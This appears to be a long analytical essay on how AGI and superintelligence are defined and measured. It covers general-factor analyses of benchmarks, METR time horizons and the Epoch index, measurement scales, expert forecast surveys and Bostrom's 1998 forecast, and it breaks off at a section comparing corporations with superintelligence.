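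The paper's case for specialization rests partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. Suppose a lamp has been on for nine evenings in a row. If both outcomes for the tenth evening count equally, guessing "off" will do as well as guessing "on". But the real world has regularities, and one method can be better than another at exploiting nearly all of them. The paper's other argument is more convincing. Computing power used for chemistry isn't available for chess, so a system that concentrates on one task can usually get further at it. This is a reason to expect many specialized systems instead of one that is best at everything, but not a reason to expect those systems to be weak.

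Goldfeder and colleagues would measure progress by how fast a system adapts to new tasks. This resembles Chollet's definition and has the same problem as universal intelligence, since a system may adapt quickly to some tasks and slowly to others.

### The general factor in people

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, a single factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variance in people's scores on a set of mental tests (how much the scores differ from person to person). For the ten tests with correlations of 0.5, one factor would account for 55 percent, which is within that range. The factor changes little when researchers extract it from different sets of tests, with the results correlating above 0.95, and it predicts education, job performance and health.

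None of this shows that the brain contains a single general ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that overlapping processes would produce the same pattern. If the brain has 1,000 small, independent processes and each test draws on 500 at random, any two tests share about 250, so their scores correlate at about 0.5, although no process is general. In another theory, abilities start out separate and help one another develop during childhood.

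The general factor describes only how people differ from each other. An ability that everyone had to the same degree would contribute nothing to it, however much people relied on that ability. A machine might lack such an ability and still score well on intelligence tests, so we can't use people's positions on the human scale to place a machine.

### The general factor in language models

Researchers have repeated this kind of analysis with language models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two early attempts. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found three related factors, which they called comprehension, language modeling and reasoning. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac found one factor on which every benchmark depended. They preferred to call it achievement rather than intelligence, because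 it looked more like learned knowledge than skill at solving new problems.

Later studies have mostly found that one factor dominates. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed ten widely used benchmarks and found that a single factor was enough to explain the results. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found the same on public leaderboards run by Hugging Face, though two of the tests also shared a need for accurate knowledge. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) put the first factor's share at almost 70 percent but kept up to three factors.

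| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Variance due to the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| The same, allowing for release dates | 19 | 5 | 77% |

These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the benchmarks and methods differ, but they are higher than the figure for people. By the same bell-curve calculation as before, with ten tests and a share of 75 percent, one model would beat the other on every test in about 37 percent of randomly chosen pairs.

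The last two rows of the table show one reason for caution. Later models are better than earlier ones at nearly everything, so scores on different tests will correlate strongly in any sample that covers several years, whatever the reason for the improvement. Among children aged 4 to 14, running speed would correlate with arithmetic because older children do better at both. Model size can have a similar effect. In the study by Burnell and colleagues, the comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a model. Developers also train their models on much of the same internet text and aim for high scores on the same benchmarks.

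Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that could produce such data, and benchmark scores would look much the same in both. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, so raising it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all.

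Epoch's own analysis provides slight evidence for the contingent world. The first component accounted for about half the variance. A much weaker second component was associated with being good at long computer-use tasks and bad at vision and advanced mathematics, and the models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and the skill apparently hadn't carried over to mathematics. Epoch acknowledges that this evidence is weak, since the second component was only borderline statistically significant.

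A forecast depends heavily on which of these worlds we live in. In a deep world, an AI that improved itself by working on software would also get better at persuasion and strategy as a side effect. In a contingent world, someone would have to work on each of these skills separately, and that might require data that could only be collected from the outside world.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports that the general factor may be weakening. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92 percent of the variance in scores among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64 percent among those released after September 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length. But the later group contained only four models, so the drop may mean little.

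The benchmarks also leave out much of what people do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete. METR (2026) reported in January that models could handle tasks of similar length in mathematics and software, but that their limit was 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that required using a computer by looking at the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a limit of about two minutes at making coffee in the real world. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked newer models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A factor that explains most of the variance on benchmarks may therefore reflect ability only at work whose results are easy to check.

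### Order, distance and multiples

Even if all abilities rose and fell together perfectly, the result might only be a ranking. Places in a race form an ordinal scale. The runner in second place finished before the one in third, but the gap could be a second or an hour. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, equal steps mean equal differences, so a rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as one from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10, because the zero on the Celsius scale is arbitrary. Multiples are also meaningful on a ratio scale, such as Kelvin, which starts at absolute zero. On that scale, the same two temperatures are about 283 and 293, a difference of 3.5 percent.

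Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that measures of AI capability can rank models roughly but can't show how far apart they are or how many times more capable one is than another. Someone who gets six out of ten on a mathematics test has 50 percent more marks than someone who gets four and is probably better at mathematics, but that doesn't make them 50 percent better at it.

If AI systems can only be ranked by capability, any change of scale that preserves the ranking is allowed. Suppose the best AI system scores 100 in one year and the best score doubles every year after that. The table gives each score, its logarithm, and the logarithm of that logarithm.

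| Year | Score | Logarithm | Logarithm of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2.00 | 0.301 |
| 2 | 200 | 2.30 | 0.362 |
| 3 | 400 | 2.60 | 0.415 |
| 4 | 800 | 2.90 | 0.463 |
| **Progress looks** | **exponential** | **steady** | **slower each year** |

Every column ranks the same systems in the same order. If the order is all there is, no column is more accurate than the others, and the claim that "intelligence is growing exponentially" reflects only the choice of column. The same is true of the claim that progress is hitting diminishing returns. It is also true of any conclusion about the shape of growth drawn from Bostrom's rate equation, until someone gives its I a unit.

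Testers traditionally calculate IQ by ranking people by their total scores and then assigning numbers so that the results form a bell curve with an average of 100. The gap between 85 and 100 equals the gap between 115 and 130 only by convention, so IQ scores can't establish that the two gaps represent equal differences in intelligence.

A better theory of intelligence might eventually supply real units for measuring it. Equal steps on early mercury thermometers didn't match equal steps on alcohol ones, and physicists resolved the discrepancy only when they understood heat well enough to define temperature independently of any liquid. Lewis mentions that something similar could happen for intelligence but doesn't assume it will.

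### The same progress as a line and as an explosion

The shape of AI progress on a graph depends on the scale used to measure it, as two widely cited graphs show. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into a single number, according to Epoch AI. By Epoch's count, the best score rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026, which is close to a straight line. METR's time horizon measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that time horizons are growing exponentially, doubling about every 3.6 months and so becoming about ten times as long each year.

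Epoch calculates its index with an equation for a model's score on a benchmark:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. If α is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. Models one, two and three units more capable score 73, 88 and 95 percent. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores. Models tested on both old and new benchmarks link the easy tests to the hard ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the method, compares it to chess websites that rate puzzles as well as players.

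The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and it says that absolute values are meaningless. It does claim that steps of the same size are comparable, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. That claim depends on Epoch's assumption that the S-shaped curve has the same basic shape for every benchmark. Under this assumption, a rise from 88 to 95 percent on a benchmark equals one from 50 to 73 percent. Lewis says that other curves can fit the data just as well.

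He concedes that a different curve would change the details more than the overall picture. He is more worried that people design benchmarks to separate the models of the day. If new benchmarks separate models more sharply than old ones did, the index could show faster progress even if the models are not improving any faster. Both graphs appear to steepen in 2024, and he suspects this may come from the tests. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures, but these concentrate on programming and mathematics. It found none on WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark, but it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models.

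*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR pays professionals to complete tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Models then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each. METR fits a curve to each model's chance of success against the human time, and the horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50 percent. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish much faster. A model can also be unreliable on tasks shorter than its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third.

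METR's curve has the same S shape as Epoch's, and the chance of success depends on the logarithm of the model's horizon minus the logarithm of the time the task takes a human. The logarithm of the horizon therefore corresponds to C in Epoch's equation. Epoch publishes the equivalent of the logarithm, while METR publishes the horizon itself, so Epoch's graph is straight and METR's curves upward. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months doubles 3.3 times a year, so 14 points a year on Epoch's index is about 4 points per doubling. This is fairly close to the figure of about 5 that Epoch gave when it launched the index.

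Lewis therefore thinks the two graphs show essentially the same thing. Kelly wrote in 2017 that he had looked for evidence that AI's performance was growing exponentially and found none. Time horizons are now the sort of evidence he was looking for, but the index would not convince him, even though it covers the same models.

### Is a doubled time horizon a doubled ability?

Hours have a true zero, so one horizon can be twice as long as another, but the model with the longer horizon isn't necessarily twice as capable. METR estimated a horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. Lewis points out that if capability were proportional to the horizon, the step between these two versions would be larger than all previous progress in AI combined. He suggests that the curve may be exponential because the time people need grows very quickly as tasks get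 harder. Someone may answer a multiplication question in a second but need months to learn enough to solve a problem from a doctoral course.

Tasks don't get steadily harder for AIs as the time humans need for them increases. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that they do. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly harder for the AIs than tasks that take about 2 minutes, but difficulty rose with longer tasks. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This suggests that even the logarithm of the time horizon isn't a proper interval scale, at least for short tasks.

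The rate of doubling is better established than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how the analysis treats the human times. Counting failed attempts, for example, raised horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. This is expected because if every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, and the time between doublings stays the same. METR (2026) estimated in March that other reasonable curves would lower recent models' horizons by up to 35 percent.

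An error that grew over time would be more serious, because it would change the trend. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the benchmark-based estimates with data that OpenAI and Google have published about how their own staff use AI. At a success rate of 80 percent, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as at Google. He also finds that the gap is widening. The comparison is imperfect, since METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can check the results, while employees use AI for whatever they are working on. But most valuable work is more like the employees' tasks. If horizons on real work are growing more slowly, the doubling time of 3.6 months applies to a narrower kind of ability than forecasters usually have in mind.

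### Claims that survive a change of scale

Some claims about an intelligence explosion require only a ranking. A forecaster can predict that a machine will outperform every human at each task on a list by a certain date, and changing the scale won't affect whether the prediction is true. Chalmers's third level of machine, which is as far beyond the best human as that human is beyond a mouse, requires comparing two distances. People can sometimes do this roughly without units. Most would agree that the gap between a mouse and a human is larger than the gap between two humans, but it would be much harder to say when a machine was as far above us as we are above a mouse.

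Claims that progress is speeding up are vulnerable too. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR measured this acceleration on AECI, a benchmark index that Anthropic uses, and thought AI had probably caused much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, which makes the evidence hard for outsiders to assess. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) argues that if this kind of acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence very soon.

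Suppose an index rises from 100 to 110 in one year and from 110 to 129 in the next. Progress was 1.9 times as fast in the second year only if a point above 110 represents as much improvement as a point below it. If the benchmarks happen to be spaced so that points above 110 are 1.9 times easier to gain, progress did not speed up.

Comparing how long the same progress takes with and without AI avoids this problem. Suppose researchers working with AI take 12 months to get from 110 to 129, and the same researchers would have needed 23 months without it. AI has then made that progress about 1.9 times as fast. This ratio is the same on every scale because it compares only the time taken to get between the same two points. The 23-month figure has to be an estimate, since nobody can observe a leading AI company working without AI. Even so, a forecaster who wants to show that AI is improving itself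 should prefer this kind of evidence to a steeper line on a graph.

The most extreme kind of intelligence explosion can also be described when levels of intelligence are ranked but have no units. In one version of Bostrom's equation, intelligence becomes infinite at a fixed date. Without units, this means that the machine has passed every existing level by that date. Under exponential growth, the machine also passes every level eventually, but there is no date by which it has passed them all. No change of scale that keeps the levels in order can turn one case into the other. Nobody could observe this difference between the growth models directly, because physical limits would stop a real machine first.

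For people who worry about having too little time to respond, the time between new abilities matters more than the shape of the intelligence curve. A forecaster can name abilities that are important in themselves, such as doing AI research without human help, breaking into well-defended computer networks or running a factory without people, and estimate how many months will separate them. If the gap is six months, governments will have six months to respond, whether the graph of intelligence is a straight line or an exponential curve.

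## How much a forecast changes with the definition it uses

Even after a forecaster chooses an ability to forecast, the way they describe it can move the date by decades. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and Katja Grace and colleagues reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others, chosen at random, estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Sarma and colleagues give median dates of 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

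### Tasks, occupations and 69 years

An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. The occupation milestone should therefore arrive no later than the task milestone, but the respondents put it 69 years later. In a similar survey a year earlier, the dates were 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations, a gap of 104 years. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and the forecasts moved 13 years earlier for tasks and 48 years earlier for occupations.

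The format of the questions doesn't explain the gap, because the survey used the same two formats for both milestones. Some respondents gave the year in which a milestone would become 50 percent likely, while others gave its probability by a fixed year. Framing effects like this can shift a date by 10 to 15 years, according to Sarma and colleagues.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation of labor requires economic deployment as well as capability. The survey's wording is evidence against this, because the question was when occupations would become *automatable*, and the instructions for both questions were to consider feasibility, not adoption. Some respondents may have ignored the instructions, since it is hard to imagine truck driving ending as a job without imagining companies buying self-driving trucks.

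Physical work doesn't distinguish the milestones either, because "every task" includes plumbing. The word "task" may still make people think of desk work, while "occupation" suggests plumbers and nurses. The order of the questions probably added to this difference. Before giving a date for all occupations, people gave dates for particular ones, such as surgeon, and for one they expected to be among the last automated, so they had just been thinking about the hardest cases. That could make 2116 the more considered answer, or it could mean that one hard-to-automate occupation pushed the date later. The survey doesn't show which, but the two dates can't both be good estimates of what these researchers believe. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) takes the framing effects as a sign that most experts haven't thought much about the subject.

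In a 2012 and 2013 questionnaire, described in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom deliberately avoided terms such as "human-level" and asked about a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert replied that they couldn't say what a typical human was. Müller and Bostrom later wished they had said whether "most professions" meant most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do.

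Of the 549 people invited to take the survey, 170 answered. The median respondent gave even odds that a machine that met the survey's definition would exist by 2040. The mean was 2081, because some people chose very distant years and the form allowed any year up to 5000. Using the mean instead of the median therefore moved the date 41 years later, even though the definition was the same.

Müller and Bostrom also report a small survey that better isolates the effect of the milestone. At a 2009 conference on AGI, 21 participants estimated when AI would reach three milestones. Their even-odds dates were 2030 for passing a third-grade school exam, 2040 for passing a Turing test and 2045 for research worthy of a Nobel Prize. Because the same people gave all three dates at the same time, the 15-year spread must come from the milestones. By 2023, language models were passing exams much harder than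 the third-grade one.

### Forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses an unusually exact definition of AGI. The system must be commercially available and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Its performance is compared with how well people did those tasks in 2025, and running it may cost at most five times as much as human labor. When the institute surveyed its panel in April and May, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records.

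These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80 percent likely. Combining the two medians gives roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050 and even odds only in the late 2050s. The forecast event also differs slightly from the one in the definition, because the date is when most of the panel will *agree* that AGI exists. A panel could be slow to notice, or could argue about one awkward occupation for years. According to comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised an earlier report after readers found an error in how it had presented a question of this type.

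The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, expects much faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in November that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, uses a less demanding milestone. By "Minimal AGI" he means an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* reported his provisional estimate in November 2026. The AI Futures Project notes that since 2001 he has given even odds of human-level AGI by 2028.

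The *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" but doesn't define AGI. The blogger Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will score this prediction. The report normally grades its own predictions strictly. It counted only two of the previous year's ten as fully correct, and a prediction with several conditions had to meet all of them. "AGI 2027" has no conditions, so Benaich will have to choose a definition of AGI when he grades it in a year's time.

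| Milestone | Forecaster and date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Does most professions as well as a typical human | 170 experts, 2012–13 | 2040 (median) |
| Does every task better and more cheaply | AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 (median) |
| Could do every occupation better and more cheaply | AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 (median) |
| Beats 90th-percentile professionals in all non-physical occupations | Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | 2050 (median, if before 2100) |
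| Replaces the best human AI researchers | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | probably 2027 |
| Beats top experts at virtually all tasks | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Does the cognitive things people typically do | Legg, November 2026 | 65% before 2028 |
| "AGI", undefined | *State of AI Report*, October 2026 | 2027 |

Harder milestones in the table don't always have later dates. Beating top experts is harder than beating professionals at the 90th percentile, but Lifland and colleagues expect it decades before the institute's panel expects the easier milestone. Their milestone is a little more lenient in other ways, since "virtually all" allows exceptions and they don't set the same limit on cost, but these differences can hardly explain a gap of more than twenty years. The two groups disagree about what will happen, and most of that disagreement would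 remain even if they agreed on a definition.

### Evidence, method and the choice of statistic

New evidence can change a forecast date even when the definition stays the same. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. The November forecast changed mainly because of METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic, from which Lifland and colleagues infer that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold. In August, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speedup by November at less than 4 percent.

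The institute's panel answered months before METR's estimate came out, which may explain part of the difference. The panel was also too cautious about the near term. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take people 3.4 hours. METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. This is a reason to discount the panel's forecast of 2050, though mistakes about benchmarks in 2026 don't prove that the panel is wrong about every office job in 2050.

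A change of method can matter as much as new evidence. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model behind *AI 2027*. For the same milestone, an AI that far outperforms a company's best programmers, the old model had given January 2027 or September 2028, depending on how it extended the trend, and the new one gave December 2031. The largest reason for the difference was that the old model had overestimated how much AI would speed up research before reaching the milestone. In August 2026 the project changed its method again. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that, although they had defined full automation of coding, they had been extrapolating METR's time horizons without knowing what time horizon would amount to it, or whether any finite one would.

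Two summaries of the same forecast can give different years. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 was their single most likely year and that their medians were later. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, and 10 percent in each of the next two years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the cumulative chance passes 50 percent. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) points out that a group's average can also move because different people are answering. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this in one comparison by following 264 people who answered in both 2025 and 2026. Their expectations of AI's impact rose modestly.

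The same evidence may also bear on one milestone and not another. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts METR's report as evidence about automating AI research, but not about how soon such an AI would surpass experts in every other field, because that might require data that nobody can collect quickly. He is right that METR didn't measure this second step. But he also writes that Lifland and colleagues in effect "predict superintelligence in 2027", and by their own definitions they don't, because they reserve that word for something well above the best experts.

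A forecast's choice of milestone matters less to someone who expects an intelligence explosion, because machines would pass all the milestones in quick succession. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, gave a 60 percent chance that superintelligence would follow the full automation of coding within three years. Müller and Bostrom's respondents expected a longer wait. Once a machine could do most professions as well as a typical human, they gave a 10 percent chance that one greatly surpassing *every* human in most professions would follow within two years, and a 75 percent chance that it would follow within thirty. For them, the choice between these two definitions could move a date by decades. People who argue over which milestone deserves the name AGI may therefore be disagreeing about how quickly one milestone leads to the next.

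### Superintelligence as a distance above the best human

The AI Futures Project has mostly replaced the term AGI with more precise milestones, but even these have more than one meaning. The December 2025 post says that a superhuman AI researcher makes all human researchers "obsolete". The November 2026 update describes it as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Suppose the best human team makes 100 units of progress a year without AI, the AI alone makes 110, and the two together make 180. The AI meets the November description because it makes more progress alone than the humans do. But firing the researchers would reduce progress by 70 units a year, so the AI has not made them obsolete, as the December description requires.

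The project counts an AI as superintelligent only if, in nearly every kind of mental work, it is twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional. Test scores can't measure this directly. If the median professional scores 60 out of 100 and the best scores 90, a superintelligence would need 150.

The project therefore measures the gaps in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread on a bell curve. Suppose the best human in some profession is 4 standard deviations above the median, a level that about 1 person in 32,000 reaches. A superintelligence must be 8 above the best human, or 12 above the median. On a bell curve, about 1 person in 6 × 10³² would be that good. No such person has ever lived, and the project says we should imagine drawing people from parallel Earths.

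This definition is exact, but it is very hard to say what a machine that met it could do. Twelve standard deviations on an IQ test would be a score of 280, which is as hard to interpret in a machine as Bostrom's figure of 6,455. The number of standard deviations required also depends on how many people do the job. The best of a thousand people is typically about 3 standard deviations above the median, and the best of a million is nearly 5. The bar for a superintelligence would therefore rise from about 9 standard deviations to about 14. The project tries to remove this dependence by supposing that everyone who took the SAT, the American college entrance test, had trained for the profession.

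The definition also requires the AI to reach this level in 95 percent of the jobs that people in the United States do remotely, which could make it impossible to meet. In some of those jobs, the best people make almost no mistakes, so no machine could be far better than them unless working faster counts as working better. If more than 5 percent of remote jobs were like this, no AI could meet the definition, whatever it could do in science or war. The project presumably doesn't intend this, and it describes its estimates for general abilities as very rough.

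### Superintelligence as a statistical margin

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, offers a definition that testers could actually apply. Tasks are grouped into families, such as software or law. In every family, the AI has to beat teams of human experts by a statistically significant margin:

m = (average quality of the AI's work − average quality of the experts' work) / standard error

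The standard error is the spread of the differences between AI and experts from task to task, divided by the square root of the number of tasks. Chojecki suggests requiring a margin of at least 2. With invented numbers, on a quality scale from 0 to 1, the test works like this:

| Number of tasks | AI's average lead | Spread of differences | Standard error | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
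| 25 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.5 | fails |
| 400 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 2.0 | passes |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 10.0 | passes |
| 9 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.120 | 1.7 | fails |

The AI in the first three rows is equally good each time, and barely better than the experts. It fails the test with 25 tasks and passes easily with 10,000. The AI in the last row has a lead twenty times as large, but fails because there were only nine tasks. The margin measures how sure testers can be that the AI is ahead, and gives little indication of how far. It is therefore the wrong quantity for defining a word that usually means *greatly* exceeding human performance. Adding a minimum lead, say 0.2, would fix this, although somebody would have to choose the number, and no AI could achieve it where experts already score above 0.8.

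Chojecki has five other conditions, including low cost, good coordination and returns to self-improvement that mostly don't diminish. One of them requires a large advance, but it is measured against the AI's own earlier level. Under one rule he suggests, an AI with a combined score of 0.90 when it qualified as full AGI would need about 0.986 to count as a superintelligence. But he allows the top of each scale to be the performance of an expert team. In that case, 0.986 means being almost as good as the experts, so an AI with only a tiny margin could still meet this condition.

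He also proves that an earlier-stage AI, which he calls "baby AGI", will become superintelligent in finite time. The proof assumes that whenever the AI's margin in a family is too small, the margin grows by at least a fixed amount for each unit of resources the AI spends. If the margin starts at −10 and grows by at least 0.1 per unit, it reaches 2 within 120 units. The arithmetic is correct, but most of the disagreement about an intelligence explosion is over whether margins would keep growing like that.

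### Do the systems of late 2026 qualify?

Some researchers think AGI is already here. In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that current language models have human-level general intelligence. They don't think general intelligence requires perfection or mastery of every field, because no human has either. This is a fair standard. A 2026 model would outscore an ordinary adult on almost all tests of mathematics, programming, law and a dozen languages, yet few people would deny that the adult has general intelligence.

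The best reply is that the adult can do things the model can't, and that nearly every job requires them. For example, GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory in the tests of Hendrycks and colleagues. An employee who knew everything on the first day but learned nothing afterward would be very useful for some work and very poor at much of the rest. Kokotajlo, who expects rapid progress, named learning on the job and learning from little data as the two most plausible limits of current methods, though he thought developers might overcome both within a few years.

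How much such a gap matters depends on how a definition combines abilities. Chojecki writes that in the test of Hendrycks and colleagues, strength in one ability can't mask a severe deficit in another. But the test adds up ten equally weighted abilities, so a system with full marks on nine and zero on memory would score 90 percent, which is nearly AGI. Chojecki's own index multiplies the scores, so the same system would score zero.

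Present systems probably meet the weaker definitions of AGI, which compare a machine with a typical person on a broad range of self-contained mental tasks. Legg evidently thinks they don't meet even his definition, since he still treats Minimal AGI as a future event. Present systems don't meet definitions that require doing whole jobs in every office occupation. Lifland and colleagues agree that AI can't do this yet, but think it may be about a year away.

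No current system is a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, but recent results in mathematics make the claim that one is less absurd than it would have been in 2025. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists results from ten days in November. People using AI produced a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years, and proofs separating major classes in algebraic complexity theory. A 16-year-old solved combinatorial conjectures with AI software she ran from her laptop. The list also includes a candidate theory of quantum gravity and a proposed definition of the Standard Model of particle physics. These two differ from the proofs because a computer can check a proof but not whether a theory of gravity is true of the world.

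VentureBeat adds that human researchers still choose the problems, supply the initial strategies and interpret the results. This matters a great deal for a forecast of machines that pursue research by themselves, but it matters for a definition based on performance alone only if the machines would do much worse without that help.

Bostrom's phrase "virtually all domains of interest" is also vague about how to count domains. If mathematics is one of 20 domains, a machine that is superhuman only at mathematics covers 5 percent of them. If we divide mathematics into ten domains, the same machine covers 10 of 29, or 34 percent. Both figures are far from "virtually all", and the missing domains include negotiation, management and politics, which matter most to scenarios in which machines take power.

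### Bostrom's forecast of 1998

Bostrom's first paper on the subject outlined "the case for believing" that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century, or by about 2033. In a 2008 postscript, Bostrom explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately and that, all things considered, he gave superintelligence by 2033 a probability below 50 percent. People still sometimes cite the paper's claim as a prediction.

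Bostrom started by estimating the brain's computing power. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 5,000 connections each. If each connection carries 100 signals a second, and each signal contains 5 bits, the brain performs roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. The roboticist Hans Moravec had reached a figure a thousand times lower, 10¹⁴, by comparing the retina with computer programs that detect edges in images. The fastest supercomputer at the end of 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. Assuming supercomputer speeds kept doubling every 12 to 18 months, Bostrom expected them to reach 10¹⁴ between 2004 and 2008 and 10¹⁷ between 2015 and 2024.

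This part of the forecast was very accurate. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed the lower figure by 2005, as Bostrom noted in another postscript, and the fastest supercomputer passed the higher one in 2018. Neither event produced human-level AI, which is consistent with hardware being necessary but not sufficient.

His account of the software was less accurate. He thought researchers would learn the brain's basic principles from neuroscience, perhaps by 2012, and copy them. He was right that the successful machines would be neural networks that learned for themselves. But he doubted that backpropagation, the standard method of training such networks, would work well beyond a few thousand neurons, and he expected researchers to need learning rules closer to the brain's. Developers instead used backpropagation to train networks with billions of adjustable connections, mostly on text, so his plausible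 date rested partly on a method that nobody needed.

The plausibility of 2033 now depends more on which forecasters one believes than on how one defines superintelligence. Lifland and colleagues think AI may surpass top experts at virtually everything before 2028, which would leave five years for it to become "much smarter". The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2039, assuming it comes this century, or about 20 percent without that assumption. Their chance for 2033 must be lower, and their AGI is a much easier milestone than Bostrom's superintelligence, which also required general wisdom and social skills.

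## How institutions compare with the definition of superintelligence

In 1998 Bostrom denied that companies were superintelligences, partly because they did badly at tasks such as real-time conversation. Doing badly at one kind of task is weak evidence against superintelligence, since a machine could also be bad at one thing and far better than people at nearly everything else. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* makes the comparison more systematically, by going through the properties that a very advanced AI would have and assessing which of them companies share.

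### Where companies beat people and where they don't

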